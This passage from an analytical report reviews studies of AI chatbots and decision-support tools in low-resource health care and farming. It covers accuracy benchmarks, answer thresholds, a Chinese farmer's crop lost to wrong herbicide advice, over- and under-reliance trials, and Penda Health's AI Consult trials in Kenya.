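Evidence from health care is more favourable to chatbots. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) gathered 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda. They put the questions to five models: Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, an open model specialised in medicine. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses from Rwanda also answered the questions.

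Senior doctors scored the answers to 506 of the questions from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including accuracy, omissions, likely harm and fit with local conditions. Gemini and GPT-4o averaged about 4.5, and all five models scored higher than the clinicians. Gemini scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. Four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda but still beat the clinicians, while Meditron's output in that language was unusable. A model's answer in English cost about a third of a US cent, compared with $3.80 for a nurse's and $5.43 for a general practitioner's.

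The health workers had no telephone advice service of this kind, so the clinicians represented an ideal alternative. In practice, workers often have to decide alone or refer the patient, and the models' advantage over that status quo could be larger.

The scoring may have favoured the models, however. Rutunda and colleagues note that the doctors seemed to prefer long, structured answers. The clinicians scored well on leaving out irrelevant material (about 4.0) and badly on omissions (about 3.3). They earned a fixed fee per question, so longer answers did not increase their pay. A health worker treating a sick child may find three lines from a nurse more useful than a full page, unless the nurse has left out a danger sign.

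The questions were also unusually clear and complete. The researchers had trained the health workers to describe the patient fully and to record in a quiet place, and linguists corrected the transcripts. Nurses removed more than a fifth of the recordings (1,534 of 7,143) for reasons that included missing information. The test therefore can't show whether a model would have asked for missing details, the task on which the models in *KrishokChat* did worst.

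### What a written answer can show

Scoring written answers quickly shows whether a model can answer questions on a subject correctly, which topics it handles badly and what it tends to leave out. Operators can also compare the model directly with local professionals on the same questions. A model that does badly on complete, correctly transcribed questions is unlikely to do better over a noisy phone line, so an operator can rule it out before any farmer or patient uses it.

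A high score is less informative because it does not show that the user would have supplied the right details, understood the answer or been able to buy the drug. An average also hides rare dangerous answers. If 99 answers score 4.6 and one dangerous answer scores 1, the average is still 4.56.

The Rwandan and Bangladeshi results are also compatible, because the two studies graded answers differently. The Rwandan doctors rated whole answers on a scale, while the Bangladeshi researchers required an exact match on chemical and dose. An otherwise excellent answer with one wrong number could score well in Rwanda but would fail in Bangladesh. In farming, the reference answer is itself uncertain. Collis and colleagues found it difficult to write nontrivial questions with a single correct answer in every context.

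Having experts check every answer after launch would fill some of these gaps. But Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, and if each asked one question every working day, the reviews would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid its reviewers.

### When a system should answer

A system that could be wrong needs a rule for when to answer. Suppose an answer brings the user a gain G if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong, and that she gains and loses nothing if the system declines. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, answering is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive only when

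p > L / (G + L)

A hypothetical farmer will harvest ten bags of maize if she does nothing. The right spray would save another two bags from pests, and the wrong one would kill the whole crop. The system should recommend a spray only if its chance of being right exceeds 10 / (2 + 10), or about 83%.

The *KrishokChat* results give a rough idea of whether current systems meet such a threshold. Excluding omissions, 85% to 93% of answers were correct when the models had the right passage, so all six would pass. Without the passage, Gemini, Gemma, GPT-OSS-120B and KrishokChat-4B scored 73% to 80% and would fail. A deployed system's accuracy lies between these figures because its search finds the right passage only some of the time. The threshold is lower for most wrong sprays, though, because they do far less damage than the one in the example.

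The rule assumes that declining to answer leaves the user no worse off, but she may get worse advice elsewhere. If she will otherwise spray whatever the dealer recommends, with the same possible gain and loss, the chatbot should answer whenever it is more likely than the dealer to be right. For example, if the dealer is right 40% of the time, a chatbot that is right 70% of the time should answer, even though it falls short of the 83% threshold.

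Medical advice can also do harm by leaving out information. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models on the harm from their omissions and from their wrong statements, and omissions did more harm for every model. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for wrong statements. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, but it also did the scoring.

Passing a difficult question to a human expert avoids both dangers, as long as the expert has time to reply. In *Pezego-HITL*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) therefore consider experts' workload as well as safety, helpfulness and speed in their design for Ghana's extension service.

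The 83% figure also depends on valuing every bag of maize equally, which is wrong for a household living on its harvest. Two extra bags might pay for a school uniform, but losing all ten could force the family to sell its ox or land, reducing its harvests for years. If those later losses are worth another 40 bags, L is 50 and the threshold rises to 50 / 52, or 96%.

Average harvests are misleading for such a household because it may not survive a bad season to benefit from the good ones. With advice that is right 90% of the time, the farmer would harvest an average of 10.8 bags a year, compared with ten if she never sprayed. But over five seasons she would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of losing at least one entire crop. A richer farmer could borrow or draw on savings to get through a lost crop and come out ahead in the long run. A family that can accept no more than a 1% risk of losing everything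 in a season needs advice that is right at least 99% of the time, however large the possible gain.

Often the system can reduce the possible loss instead of refusing to help. It could tell the farmer to spray one row in ten and check those plants for damage before spraying the rest. If the advice was wrong, she would then lose one bag instead of ten. Even if pests ate half the possible gain while she waited, the required probability of being right would fall to 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

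## Following wrong advice

In July 2026 a farmer in Chuzhou, a city in eastern China, sprayed all his sesame at once with a mixture that an AI app had recommended. The seedlings were dying by the next day. The fullest account is a Lizhi News report, which appears in 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026).

### The sesame field in Chuzhou

The farmer, a 67-year-old identified in the reports only as Wu, had been using the app for more than a year. He asked it when to spray and fertilise. At first he only half believed the answers, but they seemed fairly complete to him, and in time he followed whatever the app recommended.

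On 10 July he asked the app about weeds and insects in his sesame and said he wanted to spray with a drone. The app produced a plan for treating the whole farm from the air, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*. The plan listed two herbicides, haloxyfop-P and fomesafen, and two insecticides.

Haloxyfop-P was a reasonable choice because it kills grasses and spares broadleaf plants such as sesame. Fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds. Soybeans tolerate it, but a pesticide shop near Wu's farm confirmed to reporters that sesame does not. An agricultural technician told them that farmers can use fomesafen among some other crops if they aim it at the weeds, but that spraying it over a whole field, as Wu's drone did, kills the crop.

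Wu lost 150 mu (about 25 acres) of sesame seedlings. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* (2026) puts the loss at 150,000 yuan. When Wu asked the app what had gone wrong, it identified fomesafen as the cause. He might have learned this a day earlier by asking whether any of the four chemicals could harm sesame, although the question was easier for the app to answer after the seedlings had died.

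百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) identifies the app as Doubao, a general-purpose assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. A customer service worker told reporters that the software has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the internet. Small print at the top of the conversation warned that AI output may be wrong and needs checking, but Wu had never noticed it. He said a single reminder in the plan itself would have prevented the loss.

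This is one press-reported case from a middle-income country, so it can't show how often such failures happen. Newspapers rarely report cases where an app saved a farmer's crop, and the foreign coverage repeats the same story without confirming it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* relied on a machine translation that turned fomesafen into "flusulfasulfaether", a chemical that does not exist. Wu's farm is also five times the usual upper size limit for a smallholding.

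Wu could have checked the advice more easily than most of the users in earlier sections, but after a year of good answers he saw no reason to. Anhui has a public hotline, 12316, where agricultural technicians answer questions about pesticides, and 百姓关注 reports that township agents will visit a field. Pesticide labels list the crops each product is registered for. Spraying a single mu first would have taken an extra day and lost him at most about 1,000 yuan.

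### How good answers build too much trust

Wu's growing trust was partly reasonable. Suppose a new user has no idea how reliable an app is and treats every reliability *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If each answer has the same chance *p* of being right, independently of the others, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is *p*ⁿ. After seeing them, the user should weight each value of *p* by *p*ⁿ, and the average becomes

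estimated reliability = ∫ p × pⁿ dp / ∫ pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Before any answers the estimate is 1/2. After five right answers it is 6/7, and after 20 it is 21/22, or about 95%.

The formula works only if the next question resembles the earlier ones. Which week to fertilise is a common question, and a mistake does little harm. Which herbicide to spray over a whole sesame field is a rarer question, and a mistake can kill the crop. If success on the first kind of question is no evidence of success on the second, Wu's estimate for herbicides should still be 1/2, however many good answers he has had about fertiliser. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that the new question is like the old ones, the estimate is 86% (0.8 × 21/22 + 0.2 × 1/2). A human adviser might hesitate or admit to knowing little about sesame, but Wu got no such hint from the app's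 plan.

Users also have to know which earlier answers were right, and often they don't. Suppose an app is right 70% of the time and its users notice only one in five of its mistakes. They then notice a mistake in 6% of answers, and 29% of them will notice none in their first 20 questions (0.94²⁰). Those users will put the app's reliability at 95%. If all users noticed every mistake, fewer than one in 1,000 would see none in 20 questions. Users who notice an early mistake may also give up on the app, leaving regular users who mostly haven't noticed one.

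Medical training does not reliably prevent this. Digital Health Insights, a health technology publication, describes an experiment on doctors' trust in AI in which patients recovered just as often without a treatment as with it. The doctors failed to notice that the treatment did nothing, as did lay people in an earlier study by the same team. Viñas, one of the researchers, attributes this partly to a "causal illusion", the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated.

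Even a farmer who was right to give the app a 21/22 chance of being correct should have checked this answer. If every wrong answer killed the crop, following the plan unchecked would cost an average of about 6,800 yuan (150,000 / 22). Most wrong answers do far less damage, but even if only one in 100 were that bad, the average cost would be about 68 yuan, which is a lot to pay to avoid a phone call. Users can therefore trust an app in general, as long as they recognise the few questions on which a mistake would be ruinous.

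### What FarmerChat's users do with its answers

Trust in purpose-built advisory systems can be almost universal among their users. In 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, 99% of the 450 Kenyan users interviewed about FarmerChat, Digital Green's chatbot, called its recommendations trustworthy. About 87% had no good alternative. Of those who had one, more than two-thirds thought FarmerChat's service was significantly better.

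Surveys of this kind usually rely on what people say they did, but 60 Decibels, a company that interviews the customers of businesses and charities, also used FarmerChat's records. It took each farmer's last three questions from the log and asked whether the farmer remembered any of them and what they had done as a result. The interviewers could see the questions but not the chatbot's answers, so they could not prompt anyone with the advice. Analysts then compared the farmers' descriptions with the logged answers.

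Almost all the farmers (96%) were familiar with at least one of the three questions, and 66% said they had acted on an answer. Of those who had acted, 80% described something that partly or fully matched the advice, which is about 53% of the sample if the 66% refers to all 450 farmers. The rest may have misremembered, adapted the advice to what they could afford, or misunderstood it. A misunderstanding could do harm even if the advice was right.

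The matching makes it more credible that farmers use the answers. But nobody inspected the fields, and a partial match could include a farmer who bought the right product and applied the wrong dose. Some farmers would also have done the same thing without the app.

All 450 respondents were users of the app, so their views do not represent Kenyan farmers in general. Of these, 61% were "meaningful users", people whose use of the app changes how they farm. The figure was 72% for women and 58% for men, which suggests that roughly a fifth of the respondents were women. Women also reported greater trust in the advice. The scores may be somewhat high because people tend to be polite about a free service and because 60 Decibels ran the survey in partnership with Digital Green.

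About 10% of users reported a problem with FarmerChat. Most of the problems were technical, such as slow performance or poor image recognition, and some farmers found the answers too long or complex. Farmers can see that an app is slow, but they may never find out that a dose was wrong, so a low complaint rate is weak evidence that the advice is accurate.

High trust in a chatbot is over-reliance only when its advice is wrong. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 85% of them right, and users act on 66% of them without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, they will act on about 561 right answers and 99 wrong ones.

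| | Users act on it | Users don't act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 561 | 289 |
| Wrong answers | 99 | 51 |

Users follow 99 wrong answers and ignore 289 right ones. If following an average right answer helps as much as following an average wrong one harms, a campaign to make farmers more suspicious would do more harm than good. A figure for trust doesn't measure whether users follow right answers more often than wrong ones, which is what matters. Digital Green could find this out with little extra work, because the survey has already linked questions, answers and reported actions, and agronomists would only have to grade the answers.

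Because 87% of FarmerChat users have no good alternative, following its advice may be sensible even when an answer is doubtful. The lack of alternatives also means that most users have nobody to ask for a second opinion.

### Pakistani doctors with good and bad AI advice

Researchers can measure over-reliance directly if they know which advice is wrong, and the simplest way to know is to insert errors deliberately. A group in Lahore has done this as part of a set of three trials in which doctors diagnosed written cases (vignettes).

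| Trial | Doctors | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024–25 | 58 | ChatGPT and the usual resources, or the usual resources alone | 71.4% against 42.6% |
| Second, 2025 | 44 | ChatGPT's recommendations with planted errors, or without them | 73.3% against 84.9% |
| Third, 2026 | 72 | A reliability cue and a colour-coded warning, or neither | 7.6 points higher with them |

The percentages are scores for reasoning, not shares of patients the doctors diagnosed correctly. Under the scoring scheme in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), a doctor earns points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that support or oppose each one, the final choice, and up to three sensible next steps.

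The first trial supports giving doctors the tool. All its participants had taken a course on using LLMs, which lasted 20 hours according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose computer scientist Ihsan Qazi led the study. They then had 75 minutes for up to six cases. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that, after statistical adjustment, doctors who used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) scored 27.5 points higher than those who did not, and took no longer per case.

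An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues found almost no gain. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the trial's 50 doctors had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The Lahore course may explain some of the difference between the trials, but Goh's doctors also scored far higher without help than those in Lahore, so they had less room to improve. If the cases were about equally hard, this is what we would expect when comparing the tool with the status quo, since it should help most where doctors have the least other support.

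For the second trial, the researchers again recruited doctors who had taken 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. All the doctors could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendations for the same six cases. For half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

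*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the planted errors lowered the average score by 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which the doctor's first choice was correct fell from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the doctors did equally well on the other three, their first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with errors, a fall of 29 points. So doctors usually reached the right diagnosis despite a planted error. But 30% of the doctors never looked at the recommendations. If they were unaffected, accuracy among the rest in those cases fell by about 41 points, to just under half.

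The second trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. In the first trial, ChatGPT raised scores by 27.5 points, and in the second, the planted errors lowered them by about 28 points per affected case. Together, these figures suggest that a doctor with a flawed recommendation does about as well as one with no recommendation, but this is only a guess because the trials may have differed in their cases and doctors.

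Doctors in the first trial also lost points by not relying on ChatGPT enough. ChatGPT alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who were using it. Yet Qazi's team found that the doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, typically when it had missed warning signs or details of the patient's situation. To use the model better, doctors would need to follow it more often in most cases and less often in that 31%.

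Other research finds that people often reject good advice from software. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found "algorithm aversion", where people override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest in highly trained experts. Farmers and community health workers may therefore be more likely than the doctors in these trials to rely too much on software, and less likely to ignore correct alerts, which some clinicians do.

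### From planted errors to ordinary practice

Half the recommendations in the second trial's treatment group were wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate, so the 14-point loss is not an estimate of how AI affects doctors' performance in everyday work. The first trial is a better guide because its 27.5-point gain includes the effect of any mistakes GPT-4o made on its own.

The loss per error could be larger in practice, though. A doctor who sees one absurd recommendation among six will probably read the others more carefully. Wu had more than a year of good answers before the bad one, and a clinician whose tool has been right for months may also have stopped checking. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, should make fewer mistakes. That will help most patients but give clinicians less practice at catching mistakes.

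Planted errors also differ from the errors a model makes on its own. The registration of the second trial, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), specifies the same six cases for both groups, so the errors did not depend on how hard a case was. A model's own errors are more likely in unusual cases, where the doctor is also less sure and less likely to notice them. But a researcher can make a planted error as plausible as possible, while a model's own errors are sometimes obvious.

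A written case lists all the relevant findings, whereas in a clinic the doctor may have to discover the key one by asking or examining. A mistake on a written case also harms no one. Examining a patient can provide a check that a written case can't, as when a clinical officer in Nairobi heard an infant's heart murmur through her stethoscope. Time pressure was probably no worse in the trials than in a busy clinic, since doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each.

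The participants were qualified doctors with 20 hours of AI training. Community health workers have much less medical knowledge to catch errors with, and lay people asking about their own symptoms usually have even less. The effect should be in the same direction for both groups, but its size could be quite different.

### Whether warnings could work for farmers

The third Lahore trial is encouraging because it tested a remedy. Its cue and warning raised scores by 7.6 points, about half the drop that the planted errors caused in the second trial, although scores from separate trials are not strictly comparable. Further training would be more expensive, and the doctors misled in the second trial had already had 20 hours of it.

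Doubao had a warning too, but it appeared above every conversation, so users couldn't use it to judge which answers were likely to be wrong. For that, a warning has to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and a red mark appears on 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones. Marked answers are then wrong 40% of the time, and unmarked ones less than 5%. If users followed two-thirds of all answers before the marks were added, they acted on about 7 wrong answers and 60 right ones. If they now follow 90% of the unmarked answers and 20% of the marked ones, they act on about 5 wrong answers and 75 right ones. Most of the benefit comes from good advice they would have ignored before.

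The numbers look worse for a farmer who has no other reliable source of advice. An answer with a red mark is still right 60% of the time in this example, which may well be better than the local dealer's advice. A doctor who sees a warning can reconsider the case or consult a reference work, as the Lahore doctors could in the first two trials. For a farmer, the warning has to come with something to do, such as a hotline number to call, a question for the extension agent, or an instruction to spray a few plants and wait.

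Another possible remedy is to have people make up their own minds before they see the software's answer. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that both lay people and doctors deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. The remedy should help clinicians more than farmers. Farmers did badly at naming cassava diseases in the Nuru test, so their first guesses would be a poor check on a classifier. They know much more about their own fields than about diseases, and an app could ask what they grow, what is planted next to it and how they plan to spray before it names a product.

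An operator can check pesticide advice without knowing how confident the model is. Software can look up each recommended product in the official register and show a red warning if the farmer's crop is not listed. According to the pesticide shop near Wu's farm, fomesafen is specifically for soybean fields, so an accurate register would have triggered the warning before he bought it. The check misses wrong doses unless the register lists doses, and it could block some harmless uses that nobody has paid to register. But it is cheap, and it works equally well on questions unlike any the user has asked before.

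A coloured warning is no use on a basic phone, so a voice service would have to speak it. Wu wanted a reminder in the advice, and one on 10 July might have saved his crop. But if he had heard it with every answer for a year, he would probably have learned to ignore it. A service should therefore give the warning only with advice that could destroy a crop, such as spraying a herbicide over a whole field, and give it before naming the product.

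## When good advice does not change outcomes

AI Consult, the decision-support tool at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, matches its warnings to the seriousness of the problem and interrupts a clinical officer only when it detects what looks like a dangerous mistake. In tests covering tens of thousands of visits, officers who had the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but their patients did not clearly do better.

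### How AI Consult works

A clinical officer fills in an electronic record during the visit. Each time she leaves one of the main fields (complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. It also sends instructions describing Kenyan guidelines, local diseases and Penda's own procedures, with examples of problems that warrant each colour rating. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

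AI Consult shows green as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before she continues, but she can leave her decision unchanged. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed low haemoglobin. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis did not mention anaemia, and the clinician added it.

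Penda needed several attempts to get the timing and thresholds of its alerts right, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). At first the software checked the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained her plan to the patient and felt awkward changing it. In early tests, missing details in patients' histories also triggered so many red alerts that Penda loosened the rule because it feared officers would start to ignore the alerts.

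### Fewer errors on paper

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579, probably because two digits were swapped. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover visits from March onwards.

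| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

OpenAI funded the study, chose the 108 doctors and took part in the analysis, and all but one of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The doctors did not know who had the tool, so they could not deliberately favour it. But they saw only the record, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. When OpenAI's own models rated the records, the drop in treatment errors was larger, at 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model had also influenced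 how clinicians wrote the notes.

In the first month, clinicians with the tool already made 17% fewer errors in history-taking and 14% fewer in tests. But they made only 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, and these smaller differences could have been due to chance. The software also ran in the background for clinicians without access, who couldn't see its alerts, so Penda could compare how often each group finished a visit with a red alert unresolved. The rate was 35–40% in both groups, which suggests that clinicians who could see the alerts often ignored them.

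Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, tracked each clinician's unresolved alerts and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because Penda had also fixed delays that made some alerts arrive too late. Towards the end, the clinicians who had ignored the most alerts began ignoring more of them again.

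Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Penda reached only 39% of patients for this follow-up. Patients' later behavior can also be a misleading measure of good care. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

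### The randomised trial

A trial designed to measure patients' health began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. By mid-July they had enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis, and two authors held stock options in Penda.

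The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family doctors, who did not know whether the officer had the tool, then judged each reported event.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one, so the raw odds ratio is

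(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

Before adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment, they were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

### How the adjusted result can reverse the raw one

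Raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions when officers with and without the tool are spread unevenly across clinics. In a hypothetical trial with two clinics, the first has sicker patients and, by chance, more officers with the tool.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
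| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Patients do better with the tool in each clinic, yet the totals make it look harmful. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The Kenyan groups were uneven in the same way. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman than at Pipeline, that difference alone would make the tool look worse in the raw totals. A few officers with many treatment failures among their patients could have a similar effect.

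The adjusted result is the better guide, because randomly assigning 103 officers balances the groups much less reliably than randomly assigning thousands of patients would. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the result is not clear evidence of a benefit. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

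### Better notes, the same prescriptions

The tool clearly improved the records again. In 2,000 visits reviewed by family doctors, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. One of the universities behind the trial announced it under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, which fairly describes these results but not the main outcome. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote rather than in the care they gave.

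Prescribing hardly changed. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics from officers with the tool and 79% from officers without it. Six of 30 patients who received malaria drugs from officers with the tool had a negative test or no test, compared with seven of 29 in the other group. There were too few of these patients to show anything but a very large change in malaria prescribing.

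Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, almost four times the $0.04 that the model cost to run. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the comparison excludes costs such as building and maintaining the software.

### One thousand red alerts

Family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and what the officers did about them.

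| | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Advice mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Advice unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |
| | |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Officer followed it partly | 573 |
| Officer did not follow it | 232 |

The reviewers approved of about 92% of the advice and considered 4% unsafe. But in 716 cases, they judged that the officer's decision to follow or not follow the advice was unjustified.

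This is under-reliance, the opposite of what happened when researchers in Lahore planted errors in the advice they gave doctors. Officers did not fully follow 805 of the alerts. At most 82 of those contained neutral or unsafe advice, so in at least 723 cases an officer failed to follow some or all of a recommendation that the reviewers considered at least mostly appropriate. An officer may be right to reject part of a "mostly" appropriate recommendation, but officers also did not fully follow at least 299 of the 494 recommendations rated definitely appropriate.

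Officers completely ignored only 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from visits in which they followed some or all of the advice. They may have made the easy changes, such as adding a missing detail to the notes, but kept the prescription they had already decided on.

Penda's previous version of the tool, which officers had to open with a button, had the same problem. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined 1,469 visits from 2024 and found that officers changed nothing in 62% of them. Reviewers considered 7.8% of the tool's answers potentially harmful. Officers followed 58% of this advice but only 22% of the advice that would have removed a risk to the patient.

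Officers' apparent preference for bad advice can be explained by how little they had to change to follow it. An audit of the answers that reviewers had marked as major safety concerns found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer could "follow" that advice without changing her plan, whereas following helpful advice meant changing it.

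During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending that the child's breathing be checked again and oxygen be given. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts did not appear reliably at that time.

### When the reviewer has not seen the patient

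Some of the 716 decisions may have been better than they looked to the reviewers in Nairobi, because the officers could see the patients and the reviewers had only the records. A study in Kano, Nigeria, shows how much this can matter.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers with three-year diplomas examined 660 patients at two clinics. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan and revised it after receiving feedback from an LLM. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and the worker's plan did not affect the treatment. The doctor later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

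The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the LLM had helped them provide better care. The doctors who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the LLM's feedback lowered this rate by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. After the feedback, the doctors found slightly fewer missing medicines but more useless tests.

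For 59 selected patients, senior doctors from a university and a teaching hospital also judged the plans, from the notes alone.

| Who judged the plans of the 59 patients | Plans with an error before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors reading the notes | 63% | 16 points lower |
| Doctors who had examined the patients | 93% | 4 points lower, possibly chance |

The feedback led workers to drop 30 laboratory tests for malaria that would have been negative, which saved money. But it also led them to add 27 tests for anaemia, only one of which was positive.

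Abaluck and colleagues also compared the LLM's recommendations with the plans of the doctors who had examined the patients. Only 53% of the recommended changes would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plans closer. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the useful advice. Coaching them to follow more of it would have added almost as many unhelpful changes as helpful ones.

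The doctors who saw the patients were not necessarily right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more treatment. The senior doctors may have had a better idea of the strokes the extra treatment could prevent, while the doctors who saw the patients may have known better who would keep taking the pills.

If Penda's alerts had the same weakness, its officers' reluctance would be partly sensible. But Penda had adapted its tool to its clinics over many months, and its reviewers approved of far more of the advice. Penda's officers probably ignored a lot of good advice, but fewer than 716 of their decisions may have been mistakes.

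### Why so little changed for patients

Gaps in the model's knowledge probably don't explain the unchanged outcomes. In the Rwandan study of health workers' questions, the LLMs' written answers were better than those of local clinicians, and *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports consistent results from Kenya.

Habit is a better explanation for the ignored alerts. Agweyu and colleagues point out that giving antibiotics for a fever is deeply ingrained, and a pop-up is a weak way to change something an officer does many times a day. But Penda's coaching halved the share of visits with unresolved red alerts within weeks, so officers can change their habits if someone follows up. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, because it was meant to show what happens in routine care.

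Officers who used the older version told researchers that they lost confidence in it when it suggested drugs or tests their clinics did not have. A few such suggestions can lead an officer to dismiss the next one, even when it is right.

Officers are also short of time. In the 2025 study, a typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the extra time went mostly to visits with many alerts. In the trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. If the two studies measured time in the same way, officers in the trial spent almost no extra time on the advice. Some officers write up the visit after the patient has gone to collect the medicines, so an alert about the prescription comes too late.

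Penda's care had plenty of room to improve. Treatment errors occurred in more than half of visits, and the trial found that only 46% of feverish patients in the group without the tool received proper treatment. These findings do not fit well with the possibility that care was already too good for the tool to improve it much, even though Penda regularly audits its clinicians and had raised their adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% through an earlier set of automatic reminders and other quality work. The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect, because Penda's officers had been able to use the older version since 2024 and those in the control group may have learned from it.

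The best explanation for the null result is that treatment failure was too rare to change much. If every failure was caused by a treatment error and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors, as the 2025 study found, failures would fall from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. The trial was planned around a fall from 20 to 10. It would probably have missed the smaller effect, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

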